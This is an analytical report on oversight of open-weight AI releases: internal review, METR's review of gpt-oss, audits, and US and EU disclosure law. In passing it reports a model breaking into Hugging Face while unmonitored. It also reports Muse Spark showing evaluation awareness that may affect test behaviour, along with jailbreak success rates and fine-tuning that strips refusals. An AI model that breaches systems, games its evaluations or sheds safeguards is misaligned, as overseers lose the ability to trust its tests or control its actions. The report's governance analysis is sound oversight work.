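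It is less obvious how commercial interests would bias reviewers of open-weight models than reviewers of hosted products. A company that sells access to its best model has a commercial reason to keep the weights closed, so a cautious finding may suit it. OpenAI's reviewers might have faced less pressure to approve gpt-oss, which earned the company no access fees, than to approve a new version of ChatGPT. At Meta, the pressure probably increased in August 2026, when Mark Zuckerberg publicly promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Reviewers' independence matters most after such a promise, because a finding against release would embarrass the chief executive.

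Self-assessment can also fail without any conflict of interest. Constantin reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Colleagues who share assumptions tend to miss the same things, and changing how they are paid or appointed would not fix that. Outside reviewers might notice what they miss. In November 2026, OpenAI began letting four organisations assess its safeguards from within the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for these organisations, including conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. OpenAI has published no comparable rules for members of the SAG.

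### Cases in which review delayed an open release

There appears to be no public record of an internal reviewer stopping or delaying an open-weight release against the clear wishes of commercial leadership, though a few cases come close.

When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, it published three sizes of the model. It held back a fourth, with 34 billion parameters, because the company had not had enough time to red-team that version, according to a footnote in its paper. Meta did not say who made the decision, and the delay did it little commercial harm, since businesses could use the larger and smaller versions.

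OpenAI's postponement of gpt-oss in July 2025 put it at a greater commercial disadvantage, because two competitors released strong open models in the meantime. OpenAI has not said who asked for the extra safety tests. If the Safety Advisory Group or the researchers insisted on them, the delay would be the best example so far of internal reviewers acting independently of commercial leadership.

Meta's high rating for Muse Spark in April 2026 counted against publishing the weights. The rating may not have affected the decision, because Meta was launching a closed product anyway. Six months later, when Zuckerberg wanted a successor's weights to be public, Meta published them.

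The clearest record of objections to Llama within Meta concerns copyright. Documents from a lawsuit show that employees worried about training on pirated books, and that the team got approval to use them after the question reached Zuckerberg. Without the lawsuit, the public would probably not know about these objections.

No case has been confirmed, possibly because reviewers rarely object, object early enough that the company changes its plans before announcing anything, or lose the argument in private. Companies could help outsiders tell these explanations apart without revealing secrets about a model. OpenAI, for example, could publish how many times a year its Safety Advisory Group asked for more tests or advised against a release, and how often leadership went ahead anyway.

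## Outside experts and auditors

Before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI asked three outside parties to criticise its malicious fine-tuning study: METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign who studies how well AI agents can hack. This is probably the best documented outside review of an open-weight release, because OpenAI and METR each published an account. The accounts mostly agree, but METR's is much clearer about what OpenAI did not ask the reviewers to do.

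### The review of gpt-oss

OpenAI gave the reviewers an early draft of its paper, unpublished details of the fine-tuning data and testing software, and results from o4-mini, a hosted model that OpenAI had already fine-tuned in the same way. According to METR, the reviewers also received transcripts of o4-mini's test attempts. They then had one hour to question the researchers.

OpenAI ran its experiments on gpt-oss-120b after receiving the reviewers' advice, so the advice could still change how it tested the model. But this also meant METR made its recommendations without seeing any results for gpt-oss. Its account mentions checking those results only in the published paper, and by then anyone could download the weights.

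OpenAI says it acted on 11 of the three reviewers' 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they had labelled urgent. Several of these changes concerned ProtocolQA, which tests how well models find errors in laboratory procedures. An earlier version had overestimated how well models performed, so OpenAI corrected it and tested all the models again. OpenAI also trained gpt-oss on procedures into which o3 had inserted errors, and added TroubleshootingBench.

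METR says it concentrated on ProtocolQA because it was the only one of four biology tests on which OpenAI's o3 had not already beaten the expert baseline. A mistake in that test could therefore have changed whether a model counted as High. The reviewers improved the evidence most relevant to that classification, and their advice did not all favour release. Correcting inflated scores made the models look safer, but the extra training could have made gpt-oss look more dangerous.

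OpenAI rejected three of the urgent recommendations and published its reasons. One of these recommendations was to let the models attempt every task several times and keep the best attempt. OpenAI had tried this in some experiments and expected little benefit from doing it for every task. Another was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds.

The third concerned attackers who could put most questions to a stronger hosted model and turn to an open one only when the hosted model refused. The reviewers seem to have wanted a combined score for the two. OpenAI replied that hosted models rarely refuse the harmless stand-in tasks in its tests, so the result would reveal little about real malicious requests. That is a fair answer, but it means the tests could not measure one of the main advantages an open model gives an attacker.

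METR made 17 of the recommendations and kept its own count of what happened to them:

| Subject | Recommended | Implemented, according to METR |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 |

METR writes that OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted, one more than METR counts in its table. The difference most likely comes from the recommendation for clear criteria for rating a model High, which OpenAI lists as implemented and METR considers only partly addressed.

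The combined totals are harder to reconcile. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, SecureBio and Kang made the other five. But METR marked only six of its own as urgent, which leaves six urgent ones for the other two reviewers, one more than they made in total. OpenAI may have merged overlapping recommendations, or counted an item as urgent when another reviewer did but METR did not. Its model card does not break the figures down by reviewer, so outsiders cannot check.

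These differences are small, and the types of advice OpenAI adopted are more informative. It implemented most of METR's suggestions for drawing out the model's capabilities but only a third of the additional tests suggested.

### What OpenAI kept out of the review

OpenAI considered a recommendation only if it concerned elicitation or additional tests, was relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be carried out within 14 business days using data the company could obtain. The time limit ruled out slower work, such as an uplift study with novices. An earlier version of OpenAI's guidelines had also invited advice on safeguards.

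The limit also suggests that the review took place around the time OpenAI delayed gpt-oss, though neither OpenAI nor METR gives the dates. OpenAI postponed the release on Friday, 11 July 2025, to run more safety tests. Fourteen business days from the following Monday would have ended on 31 July, five days before gpt-oss came out, so the work the reviewers asked for would have fitted into the delay.

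OpenAI did not ask METR whether it should release the weights, and METR did not try to assess the model's capabilities as a whole. The review also did not consider anyone with more resources than the attacker in OpenAI's study. METR gives the example of a well-meaning biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for its own work and then publishes the new weights, which other people could misuse. OpenAI says the experts' task was to "independently review and validate" its method, a phrase that a reader could easily mistake for an endorsement of the release.

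METR's main remaining concern was the High threshold. It had asked OpenAI for clear criteria, such as which expert baselines a model would have to exceed, and OpenAI answered that it made a holistic judgement. When METR raised the point again after publication, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning criteria written down in advance. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or the procedure for registering them.

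Pre-registering a threshold stops a company from moving it after seeing the scores. But if nobody outside the company has seen the threshold, outsiders have to trust the company that it didn't change. METR suggests that developers show their thresholds to the public or to outside reviewers before each evaluation. This would not require OpenAI to reveal anything about how to misuse a model.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions but did remove one passage. That passage compared the published paper with the earlier draft to show how OpenAI had responded to the request for clear criteria. OpenAI considers the contents of drafts confidential, so readers cannot see some of the evidence on the question METR thought OpenAI had answered least well.

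METR also reports that its recommendations went to both the researchers and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. The group could therefore compare the final experiments with the recommendations, although it may not have done so. Neither OpenAI nor METR mentions whether the company paid the reviewers.

### Four kinds of outside scrutiny

"External review" can mean several different things, and a company that has had one kind may not have had the others.

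| Kind of scrutiny | What it can find | What it can miss | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing a method | Weak tests, unclear thresholds | Mistakes in running the tests or reporting the results | METR and Kang on gpt-oss |
| Testing a model | Dangerous abilities, weak safeguards | Whether the company followed its own rules | SecureBio on gpt-oss |
| Auditing compliance | Skipped tests, missing approvals, omitted results | Dangers the company's policy does not cover | Illinois's audits from 2028 |
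| Deciding on release | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Anything missing from the evidence it receives | Nobody outside OpenAI, for gpt-oss |

For gpt-oss, SecureBio commented on the method and tested the fine-tuned model, which it found generally stronger than DeepSeek's R1-0528. All four organisations that examined Inkling for Thinking Machines Lab tested the model.

No outsider appears to have audited OpenAI's compliance with its own policy when it released gpt-oss. An auditor with access to the company's records could have settled several open questions, such as whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended the release, who gave final approval, and whether the pre-registered thresholds were set before the test results were known. The auditor would need documents and interviews, but little knowledge of biology. Audits are good at finding failures like Microsoft's release of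 WizardLM-2 without a required test. But an auditor checks a company against its own commitments, so there would be much less to check at a company like Mistral, which has not published a framework for severe risks.

OpenAI could have published the weights of gpt-oss even if all three outside experts who reviewed it had objected. By contrast, a company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it.

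Outside testers also depend on the developer for access. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how testers who use a developer's API reveal their questions to the developer, which could then train its next model on them. Testers could avoid this by running the model themselves, but developers almost never hand over the weights of their best models. To address this problem, AVERI, a non-profit that works on auditing AI companies, tested Google's Gemini in August 2026 with questions that Google could not see. The test used software and hardware protections to keep each side's material hidden, though the testers still had to trust Google for part of the process.

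Releasing a model's weights removes this problem, since anyone can then run a private test. A developer could also give reviewers the weights a few weeks earlier. It would have less to lose than the developer of a hosted model, because it plans to publish the weights anyway, but a reviewer could leak them before the developer has decided whether release is safe. The first LLaMA leaked within about a week of Meta sharing it with approved researchers.

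### Testing by governments

Several governments have institutes that test AI models, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let CAISI, then under a different name, examine new models before release. Google, Microsoft and xAI made a similar agreement in May 2026. They will share early versions of their models so that CAISI can lead assessments of the models' capabilities and security, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. All three companies have published open weights as well as hosted models, but the summary of the agreement does not distinguish between the two.

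The US government has also written a voluntary framework for vetting frontier models before release. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government discussed the framework in August 2026 with a group that included OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia. The White House has no plans to publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Outsiders therefore do not know what results would worry the government or whether it treats open weights more strictly. Smaller developers that were not at the meeting may not know either.

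Mistral says governments examined its open-weight model Large 4 before its release, but any advice they gave on publishing the weights is not public. OpenAI names no government body among the outside reviewers of gpt-oss.

Governments can test open-weight models after release without anyone's permission. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models that people could already download. When testers used a common jailbreak, one of the three, R1-0528, complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The results could warn businesses considering the model, but they came about four months after DeepSeek released it.

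*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines whether governments or private firms should audit AI. It compares auditing in nine existing regimes and concludes that public bodies should take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need deep access to a model. These tests involve sensitive information, and checking a company's claims is expensive. Private auditors, supervised by public bodies, could handle governance and security reviews, which are routine in other industries.

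For open weights, this would mean a public body helps test a fine-tuned version for dangerous biological abilities, while a private auditor checks that the right people saw the results before the upload. The new American audit rules rely on private auditors that the companies choose.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, although the White House's later statements list SpaceX instead of xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the two-page document creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called the accord morally binding.

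The companies agreed to four layers of control. They will monitor what their models can do during training and deployment, and an internal team will check that the monitoring works. An independent outside "auditor or evaluator" will assess the same controls. An independent committee of each company's board will receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor and make sure the company fixes any problems.

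The Accord originally had no deadlines. In December, the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of 2026, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also promised to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, and aim to have the board committees meet by then to review compliance.

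Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no deadline applies to the audits themselves. The deadlines also let a company hire its auditor a month before it has the minimum standards that the auditor would presumably check. The first board meetings may therefore have no audit findings to discuss.

The companies could interpret "auditor or evaluator" broadly. A firm that tests models could qualify, even if it never looked at how the company made its decisions. OpenAI might argue that one of the four organisations already assessing its safeguards from within the company fills the role.

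Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the accord's text in detail and mentions neither release decisions nor the publication of audit reports. The auditor assesses whether "controls, monitoring, and detection" work as intended. For a hosted model, that assessment could cover most of the safeguards that protect the public. An open release would leave the auditor no user monitoring to examine, so the audit would have to concentrate on the tests and safety training done before release. An auditor could ask whether the developer fine-tuned the model as an attacker would, but the reported text doesn't require the auditor to ask.

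The Accord covers several important publishers of open weights, including OpenAI, Meta, Google and Nvidia, but not Mistral, Thinking Machines Lab or any Chinese developer. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that no means of enforcing it has been announced, and quotes Mark Zuckerberg as calling the agreement "a start".

### Illinois's audit law

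Illinois passed the first state law to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. Advocates also wanted audits in California's and New York's laws, but the requirement was dropped from both, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Those laws mainly require developers to disclose information about themselves. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as part of a shift from self-reporting towards independent verification.

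The law, SB 315, takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits begin a year later. MultiState expects people who work on AI safety to use the delay to build the necessary expertise. Few organisations now have it, and the ones that do often work with the companies they would audit.

Illinois' audit requirement applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. That covers OpenAI, Meta and Google. It may not cover Mistral, whatever the company earns. California's law defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 calculations to train, and Mistral's chips could have done at most about half that many in two months of training Large 4. If Illinois uses the same threshold, Large 4 would fall below it.

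The same cut-off could exclude some open-weight models from large companies. OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors. At a precision commonly used for training, each can perform up to about 10^15 calculations a second, so the maximum is:

2,100,000 × 3,600 × 10^15 ≈ 7.6 × 10^24

Training gpt-oss took less than a tenth of the compute needed to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. An auditor examining how OpenAI handles its frontier models might therefore have no duty to look at the release of a model like gpt-oss, even though OpenAI itself must be audited. That would depend on whether the auditor checks the company's whole safety framework or only the parts that apply to models above that threshold.

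### How far the new audits reach

The table compares the two sets of rules on the points that matter most for a release decision.

| Question | White House Accord | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| When do audits happen? | No date beyond hiring the auditor | Every year from 2028 |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The company | The company |
| Who pays? | Presumably the company | Presumably the company |
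| Do audits cover release decisions? | Not mentioned | Possibly, through the company's framework |
| Who sees the findings? | A committee of the company's board | The company; the public gets a summary |
| What is the penalty for breaking the rules? | None announced | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |

Illinois's AI safety law requires the developer to "retain" the auditor, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), so the developer presumably pays the auditor too. Auditors whose clients can replace them have a reason to avoid unwelcome findings. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* cites research showing that such incentives bias financial audits in favour of management. Its best-known example is the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while earning millions from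 it in consulting fees.

Illinois partly addresses this problem by barring auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. This would stop an auditor from owning shares in the company. It can hardly rule out the audit fee, since somebody has to pay for the work, and it is less clear whether it would rule out consulting work like Arthur Andersen's. The Accord requires the auditor to be independent, but the published accounts do not explain what that means.

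Illinois requires the developer to publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the audit report, and a few general paragraphs might satisfy the law. A useful summary would at least list any steps in the company's policy that the developer had skipped. METR's account of the gpt-oss review was much more detailed and listed which recommendations OpenAI had rejected. It shows that a reviewer can publish this level of detail without revealing anything dangerous.

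The audits in Illinois examine risks and safeguards, and whether the developer complies with the law. They could also cover release decisions indirectly. California's law requires large developers to describe how they review test results and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a frontier model. If a developer's framework under the Illinois law includes such a description, an auditor could check whether the developer followed that process.

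At Meta, for instance, an auditor could look for evidence that the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk had agreed on a rating, and find out which of them had approved the release. At OpenAI, an auditor could check that the Safety Advisory Group had received every relevant test result. But an auditor would have no obvious basis for objecting if a company had followed all its rules and still made a bad decision.

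An annual audit may also take place long after a release. If a developer publishes weights in February and the auditor finds in December that it skipped a required test, the developer can still run the test, but people will have been downloading the model for ten months. The auditor would have to check the file before the upload to affect the release decision. The Accord doesn't require that, and apparently neither does the Illinois law.

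## What developers disclosed after release

For now, the public learns about a release mainly from what the developer chooses to publish and from tests that outsiders run on the weights, and occasionally from lawsuits. California, New York and the EU also require some disclosures, though part of that information goes only to regulators. Illinois's independent audits don't begin until 2028.

### What each company published, and when

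OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, together with the model card and OpenAI's paper on malicious fine-tuning. These documents included the test scores, the comparison with other open models and the expert advice OpenAI had rejected. No other release in the table came with as much evidence.

| Release | Results on severe risks | When | Safety reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (July 2024) | Two uplift studies, described in a paper | Same day, but three months after the first Llama 3 models | No significant help to attackers |
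| Llama 4 (April 2025) | Conclusions in a model card, without scores | Same day | Tests did not point to catastrophic risk |
| gpt-oss (August 2025) | Scores after malicious fine-tuning | Same day | Below High; little advance on open models in biology |
| Muse Spark Open (October 2026) | Conclusion in the announcement, which refers to a model card for details | Full report promised for later | Met the thresholds in Meta's framework |
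| Mistral Large 4 (October 2026) | Hacking scores and refusal rates | Partly with the preview, partly with the weights | No stated finding on severe risk; defenders benefit |

None of these developers appears to have named the person who approved the release or reported any internal disagreement about it.

OpenAI published some unflattering results. On PersonQA, a set of factual questions about people, gpt-oss-120b made up answers to 49% of the questions, compared with 36% for o4-mini. Wallace and colleagues also disclosed that OpenAI had reused filters from GPT-4o to remove hazardous chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material from the training data. Those filters had to provide more of the protection for gpt-oss than for the hosted GPT-4o, but OpenAI does not seem to have published how much hazardous material they miss.

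Meta disclosed less about Llama 4 than about Llama 3. The Llama 3 paper explained how the uplift studies worked and what they found. In the Llama 4 model card, Meta wrote that it had tested for chemical and biological risks and had found no risk that the model could plausibly enable a catastrophic cyberattack, but it gave no scores. Meta had adopted its first framework two months earlier, so a written policy did not lead to fuller disclosure in this case.

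When Mistral opened the preview of Large 4, it promised more details about the model's architecture, additional benchmarks and an account of its post-training, the stage in which a developer refines a model after its initial training on large amounts of text. That list did not include the red-teamers' findings or any other safety results.

### The missing report on Muse Spark Open

Meta wrote on 15 October 2026 that a full evaluation report on Muse Spark Open would be "available soon". It does not appear to have published one by 5 December, 51 days after the release. Meta published its reports on the closed versions much faster. It launched Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July, according to *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*.

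| Model | Weights | Launch | Full report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | Closed | 8 April 2026 | 28 April 2026 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed | 9 July 2026 | Apparently the same day |
| Muse Spark Open | Open | 15 October 2026 | Apparently still unpublished on 5 December |

Meta must have had the main results by 15 October, since it announced that the model met its thresholds. Writing up the results and removing details that could help an attacker take time. But Meta could have published the report before the weights, so that outside criticism could still have affected the release.

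In April, Meta promised that its reports would cover risk assessments, test results, the reasons for deployment and any remaining limitations, including shortcomings in its own evaluations. Its report on Muse Spark, a closed model, is more than 150 pages long and covers much of this.

Meta disclosed that Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo Research had seen in any model, meaning that it often produced text saying it was being tested. Meta's staff investigated and found signs that this affected its behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. None of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or affected the launch decision. The staff also acknowledged that a sufficiently sophisticated model could adjust its answers to make the whole evaluation look credible, and that behavioural tests alone could not rule this out.

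The April report also describes weaknesses that matter more once the weights are public. Attackers who adapted their prompts over several turns succeeded 44.6% of the time against Muse Spark, compared with 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 37.6% for GPT-5.4. An external team found a handful of working jailbreaks, and Meta fixed most of them in Meta AI, the hosted product, before launch. If those fixes were in the software around the model, people who download the weights would not get them. The report on Muse Spark Open could explain whether the additional safety training addressed such weaknesses in the model itself.

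### OpenAI's unpublished thresholds

OpenAI published most of gpt-oss's scores but not the scores that would have led it to rate the model High. It still does not appear to have published the pre-registered biology and chemistry thresholds it mentioned to METR. Readers can see that the model fell short of human experts at laboratory troubleshooting, but not what score would have changed OpenAI's conclusion.

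METR would ideally like developers to publish their thresholds and keep them the same across models. It acknowledges that this is difficult when a developer introduces new tests, as OpenAI did during the gpt-oss review. OpenAI could not have set a threshold for TroubleshootingBench before that test existed, and a threshold written for the original ProtocolQA might have been wrong for the corrected version. But OpenAI could have set both thresholds before it tested gpt-oss, which is when pre-registration matters most.

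OpenAI could prove that it set its thresholds before testing without publishing them immediately. Before the tests, it could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the document containing the thresholds. When it later released the document, anyone could recompute the code and confirm that the text had not changed. OpenAI might want to keep the thresholds secret because they indicate which skills it thinks an attacker most needs, but it has already published descriptions of the tests and the expert baselines, which reveal much of the same information.

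### What *Kadrey v. Meta* revealed

In July 2023, the writers Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and Christopher Golden sued Meta for training Llama on their books without permission. Meta asked the court to keep parts of its internal communications secret. In January 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria refused, writing that the request was meant to avoid bad publicity rather than protect information competitors could use.

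The documents concerned LibGen, an online library of pirated books and articles. According to one of them, Meta's AI team had approval to use LibGen for Llama 3 after an "escalation to MZ", meaning Mark Zuckerberg. An engineer had written that downloading pirated files on a company laptop didn't feel right, and a memo had warned that press coverage could weaken Meta's position in negotiations with regulators. Meta had considered licensing books instead, and its staff discussed spending up to $100 million.

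Zuckerberg testified that he had not really heard of LibGen, which makes his role less clear. He may have approved the use of such material in general terms without learning the library's name, or he may have forgotten. The employee who wrote the document may also have overstated what Zuckerberg approved.

In June 2025, Chhabria ruled that Meta's training on the plaintiffs' books was fair use, largely because they had produced too little evidence that it harmed the market for their work. He stressed that other authors with better evidence might win. The ruling did not depend on who at Meta had made the decision.

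The case is the best evidence that a contested question about Llama could reach Zuckerberg before Meta had published any framework. This one reached him because of legal and political risks. Staff knew that the company might be sued or criticised, and they wanted someone senior to decide. Because the decision was about training data, Meta had to make it long before anyone could test the finished model. LibGen contains scientific books and papers as well as novels, so the decision may have affected how well Llama 3 could answer questions about biology and chemistry.

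The filings do not establish whether anyone showed Zuckerberg the results of Llama 3's tests on hacking and weapons, or who approved publishing its weights. Since the authors' lawyers had little reason to ask for those records, the case does not show that Meta's leaders ignored catastrophic risk.

### What outsiders found after release

Within days of the gpt-oss release, people uploaded versions that no longer refused harmful requests. The researcher Jack Morris also retrained gpt-oss-20b to continue any text it was given, undoing much of its training as an assistant. He did this by adding parameters equal to only about 0.3% of the original model's total. These projects support OpenAI's assumption that attackers could easily remove the refusals.

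OpenAI's main conclusion was that gpt-oss stays below the High capability level in biology even after further training. No outside group appears to have published a repeat of that experiment. Repeating it would be expensive, OpenAI has not released the training data it used, and few organisations would want to create such a model or be able to store it safely. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, used gpt-oss as one of its American reference models when it evaluated DeepSeek, but the published comparison covered general performance and security, not biological weapons.

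On the day it released gpt-oss, OpenAI also launched a public contest with $500,000 in prizes for finding new flaws in gpt-oss-20b, the version it had not put through malicious fine-tuning. A contest can attract far more testers than a company could hire, but this one's findings came too late to affect the release decision. Entrants also looked for all kinds of bad behaviour, not only severe risks.

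Outsiders found that Meta had promoted Llama 4 with a ranking earned by a version it did not release. At launch, the company advertised that an experimental version tuned for conversation ranked second on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. When LMArena tested the released version, it ranked about 32nd. The ranking measured general ability, but safety tests have the same weakness if a company runs them on a different version from the one it publishes. OpenAI disclosed that it ran its fine-tuning tests on a near-final version of gpt-oss and said the released version had similar capabilities.

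Little independent evidence about the safety of Muse Spark Open seems to be public so far. One capability result comes from the testing company Artificial Analysis, in a chart Mistral published when it released Large 4. Muse Spark Open scored 6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 41% for Large 4 and 40% for GLM-5.3. If the model is this weak at long technical tasks, it is less likely to carry out a complicated cyberattack by itself, which would support Meta's decision. But Mistral, a competitor, chose the chart, and a very low score can also mean that a model worked badly with the testing software. The result has no bearing on biology, where Meta's concerns about the first Muse Spark were greatest.

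The outside results for Large 4 are also about capability. The French technology site LeMagIT reports in *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026) that opening the weights did little to reveal the model's strengths and flaws. According to the article, Artificial Analysis's revised tests exposed gaps in the model's programming ability but confirmed Mistral's claims about cybersecurity. Orange Cyberdefense, a large French security company, plans to test the model in depth.

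Mistral's published numbers also suggest that the revised tests changed the picture on programming. For the preview, it gave a combined score of 49.8% on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, which was the average of three tests:

(61.7 + 59.4 + 28.3) / 3 = 49.8

The released model scored 48% on the index, although its score on the third test, Terminal-Bench, had risen to 41%. If the index is still a simple average of the same three tests, the other two must now average (3 × 48 − 41) / 2, or 51.5%, down from about 60.6%. Three weeks of extra training is unlikely to have made the model that much worse at programming. A change in the tests is more likely, because the preview scores came from private runs before Artificial Analysis had publicly launched its testing software.

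The confirmation on cybersecurity is hard to use as evidence about safety, because a model that helps defenders also helps attackers. No outside tester appears to have checked Mistral's refusal rate for malicious hacking requests or measured how quickly fine-tuning would reduce it.

None of the three companies appears to have revised its risk assessment of an open-weight model after releasing the model. OpenAI relied on its original assessment of gpt-oss when it released gpt-oss-safeguard three months later. The companies may have made no revisions because the assessments were right. It may also be because a developer has little reason to reassess a model it can no longer withdraw, and because nobody outside the companies has produced evidence that would force it to.

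### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Stanford-led index scores each developer on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how it built a model, what the model can do and how people use it. A developer gets one point for each indicator on which it discloses enough. The average score fell from 58 in May 2024 to 41 in December 2025, and all three of these companies scored below 41 in the later edition.

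| Company | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 |

The researchers changed many of the indicators between the two editions, so some of the decline reflects harder questions. A company's rank is more informative. Meta and Mistral both scored higher than OpenAI in 2024 but lower in 2025, even though they were better known for open weights.

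This can happen under the scoring rules because publishing weights earns credit on only a few indicators, while many others concern training data, computing power and labour. Mistral scored zero on those others in 2025. They require specific disclosures. For example, Stanford CRFM gives a point for training hardware only if the developer reports the type and number of chips used for that particular model, not just the hardware the company generally uses.

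By that standard, Mistral has become somewhat more open since Medium 3, the model the index assessed. For Large 4, it disclosed the type and number of chips and that they were in its own data centres. This would probably earn the points for hardware and computing provider, which Medium 3 did not get. Mistral also said that the training data covered more than 160 languages, but that would probably not earn the point for languages, which requires disclosing the share of each major language.

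The index measures disclosure, not good conduct. A developer can earn the point on the treatment of data workers by stating that it doesn't know their conditions. A developer can therefore get a respectable score while publishing little about why a release was safe, or lose many points for reasons unrelated to safety. For understanding release decisions, the answers to individual indicators are more useful than the total score.

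### What California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires a developer to publish a report with basic facts about each new frontier model by the time it deploys it. If the developer earned more than $500 million in the previous year, the report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. A developer above that threshold must also publish its safety framework and, if it makes a material change to the framework, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

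Promising to publish the risk summary later would not satisfy the law, but including a short summary in a model card could. Meta therefore probably did not breach the law by leaving its full report unfinished, even if the law covers Muse Spark Open.

It may not. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at about six calculations for each active parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of a word in the training data. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion parameters at a time, so to reach the law's threshold of 10^26 calculations it would need:

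10^26 / (6 × 42 × 10^9) ≈ 4 × 10^14 tokens

That is 400 trillion tokens, about ten times as many as Meta reported for the smaller of the two Llama 4 models it released. Reinforcement learning adds to the total, and Meta could have used a great deal of it. If it didn't, the model is probably below California's threshold. Gpt-oss is also below it, and Large 4 probably is. California's law may therefore not require a public report on any of the three most prominent Western open-weight releases of the past year and a half.

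New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments negotiated with Governor Kathy Hochul, it largely follows California's law, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments removed that rule, so New York will require disclosure about a release decision but will not limit the decision itself.

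### What the EU requires of open models

The EU's AI Act applies to far more models. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with systemic risk have further duties, including adversarial testing and reporting serious incidents. By the same rule of thumb, Muse Spark Open would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 calculations if it were trained on about 40 trillion tokens, and large developers do train on that much.

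The developer of an open-source model is exempt from the technical documentation but still needs the copyright policy and the public summary. Constantin reported that the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission explained that the exemption also requires a licence that lets people use, modify and share the model without paying. Under those guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it excludes commercial use or requires large users to get separate permission.

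The Apache 2.0 licence of gpt-oss meets these conditions. OpenAI's figure for the model's computing time also puts it below 10^25 calculations, so gpt-oss probably qualifies. Muse Spark Open probably does not qualify, whatever its computing power, because Meta apparently does not let every developer use it for free.

Meta publishes summaries of its training data. *Muse Spark* (2026), an assessment by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin, examined the summary for Meta's closed model of the same name. It gave the summary 72 out of 100 for transparency, 48 for usefulness and 35 for accessibility. A summary can therefore include every section the EU's template calls for and still be hard for most people to find or use.

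### What regulators see that the public does not

The most detailed account of a release decision may be one that only a regulator can read:

| Rules | Published | Seen by the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| California | Safety framework; a report on each frontier model | Incident reports; summaries of risks from the company's internal use of its models |
| New York, from 2027 | Much the same as in California | Incident reports within 72 hours |
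| EU AI Act | Summary of training data | Technical documentation on request; serious incidents |
| EU Code of Practice | Summaries, where needed to manage systemic risk | The full framework; a detailed report on each model |

Under the safety chapter of the EU's Code, a signatory gives the Commission's AI Office a report by the time it releases a model with systemic risk. The report must explain why the company considers the risk acceptable and include its evaluation results and any outside evaluators' reports. If Mistral treated Large 4 as such a model, the AI Office should have received biological and chemical test results that Mistral does not seem to have published. The office also gets the company's framework, so the office's staff may know who at Mistral could have stopped the release.

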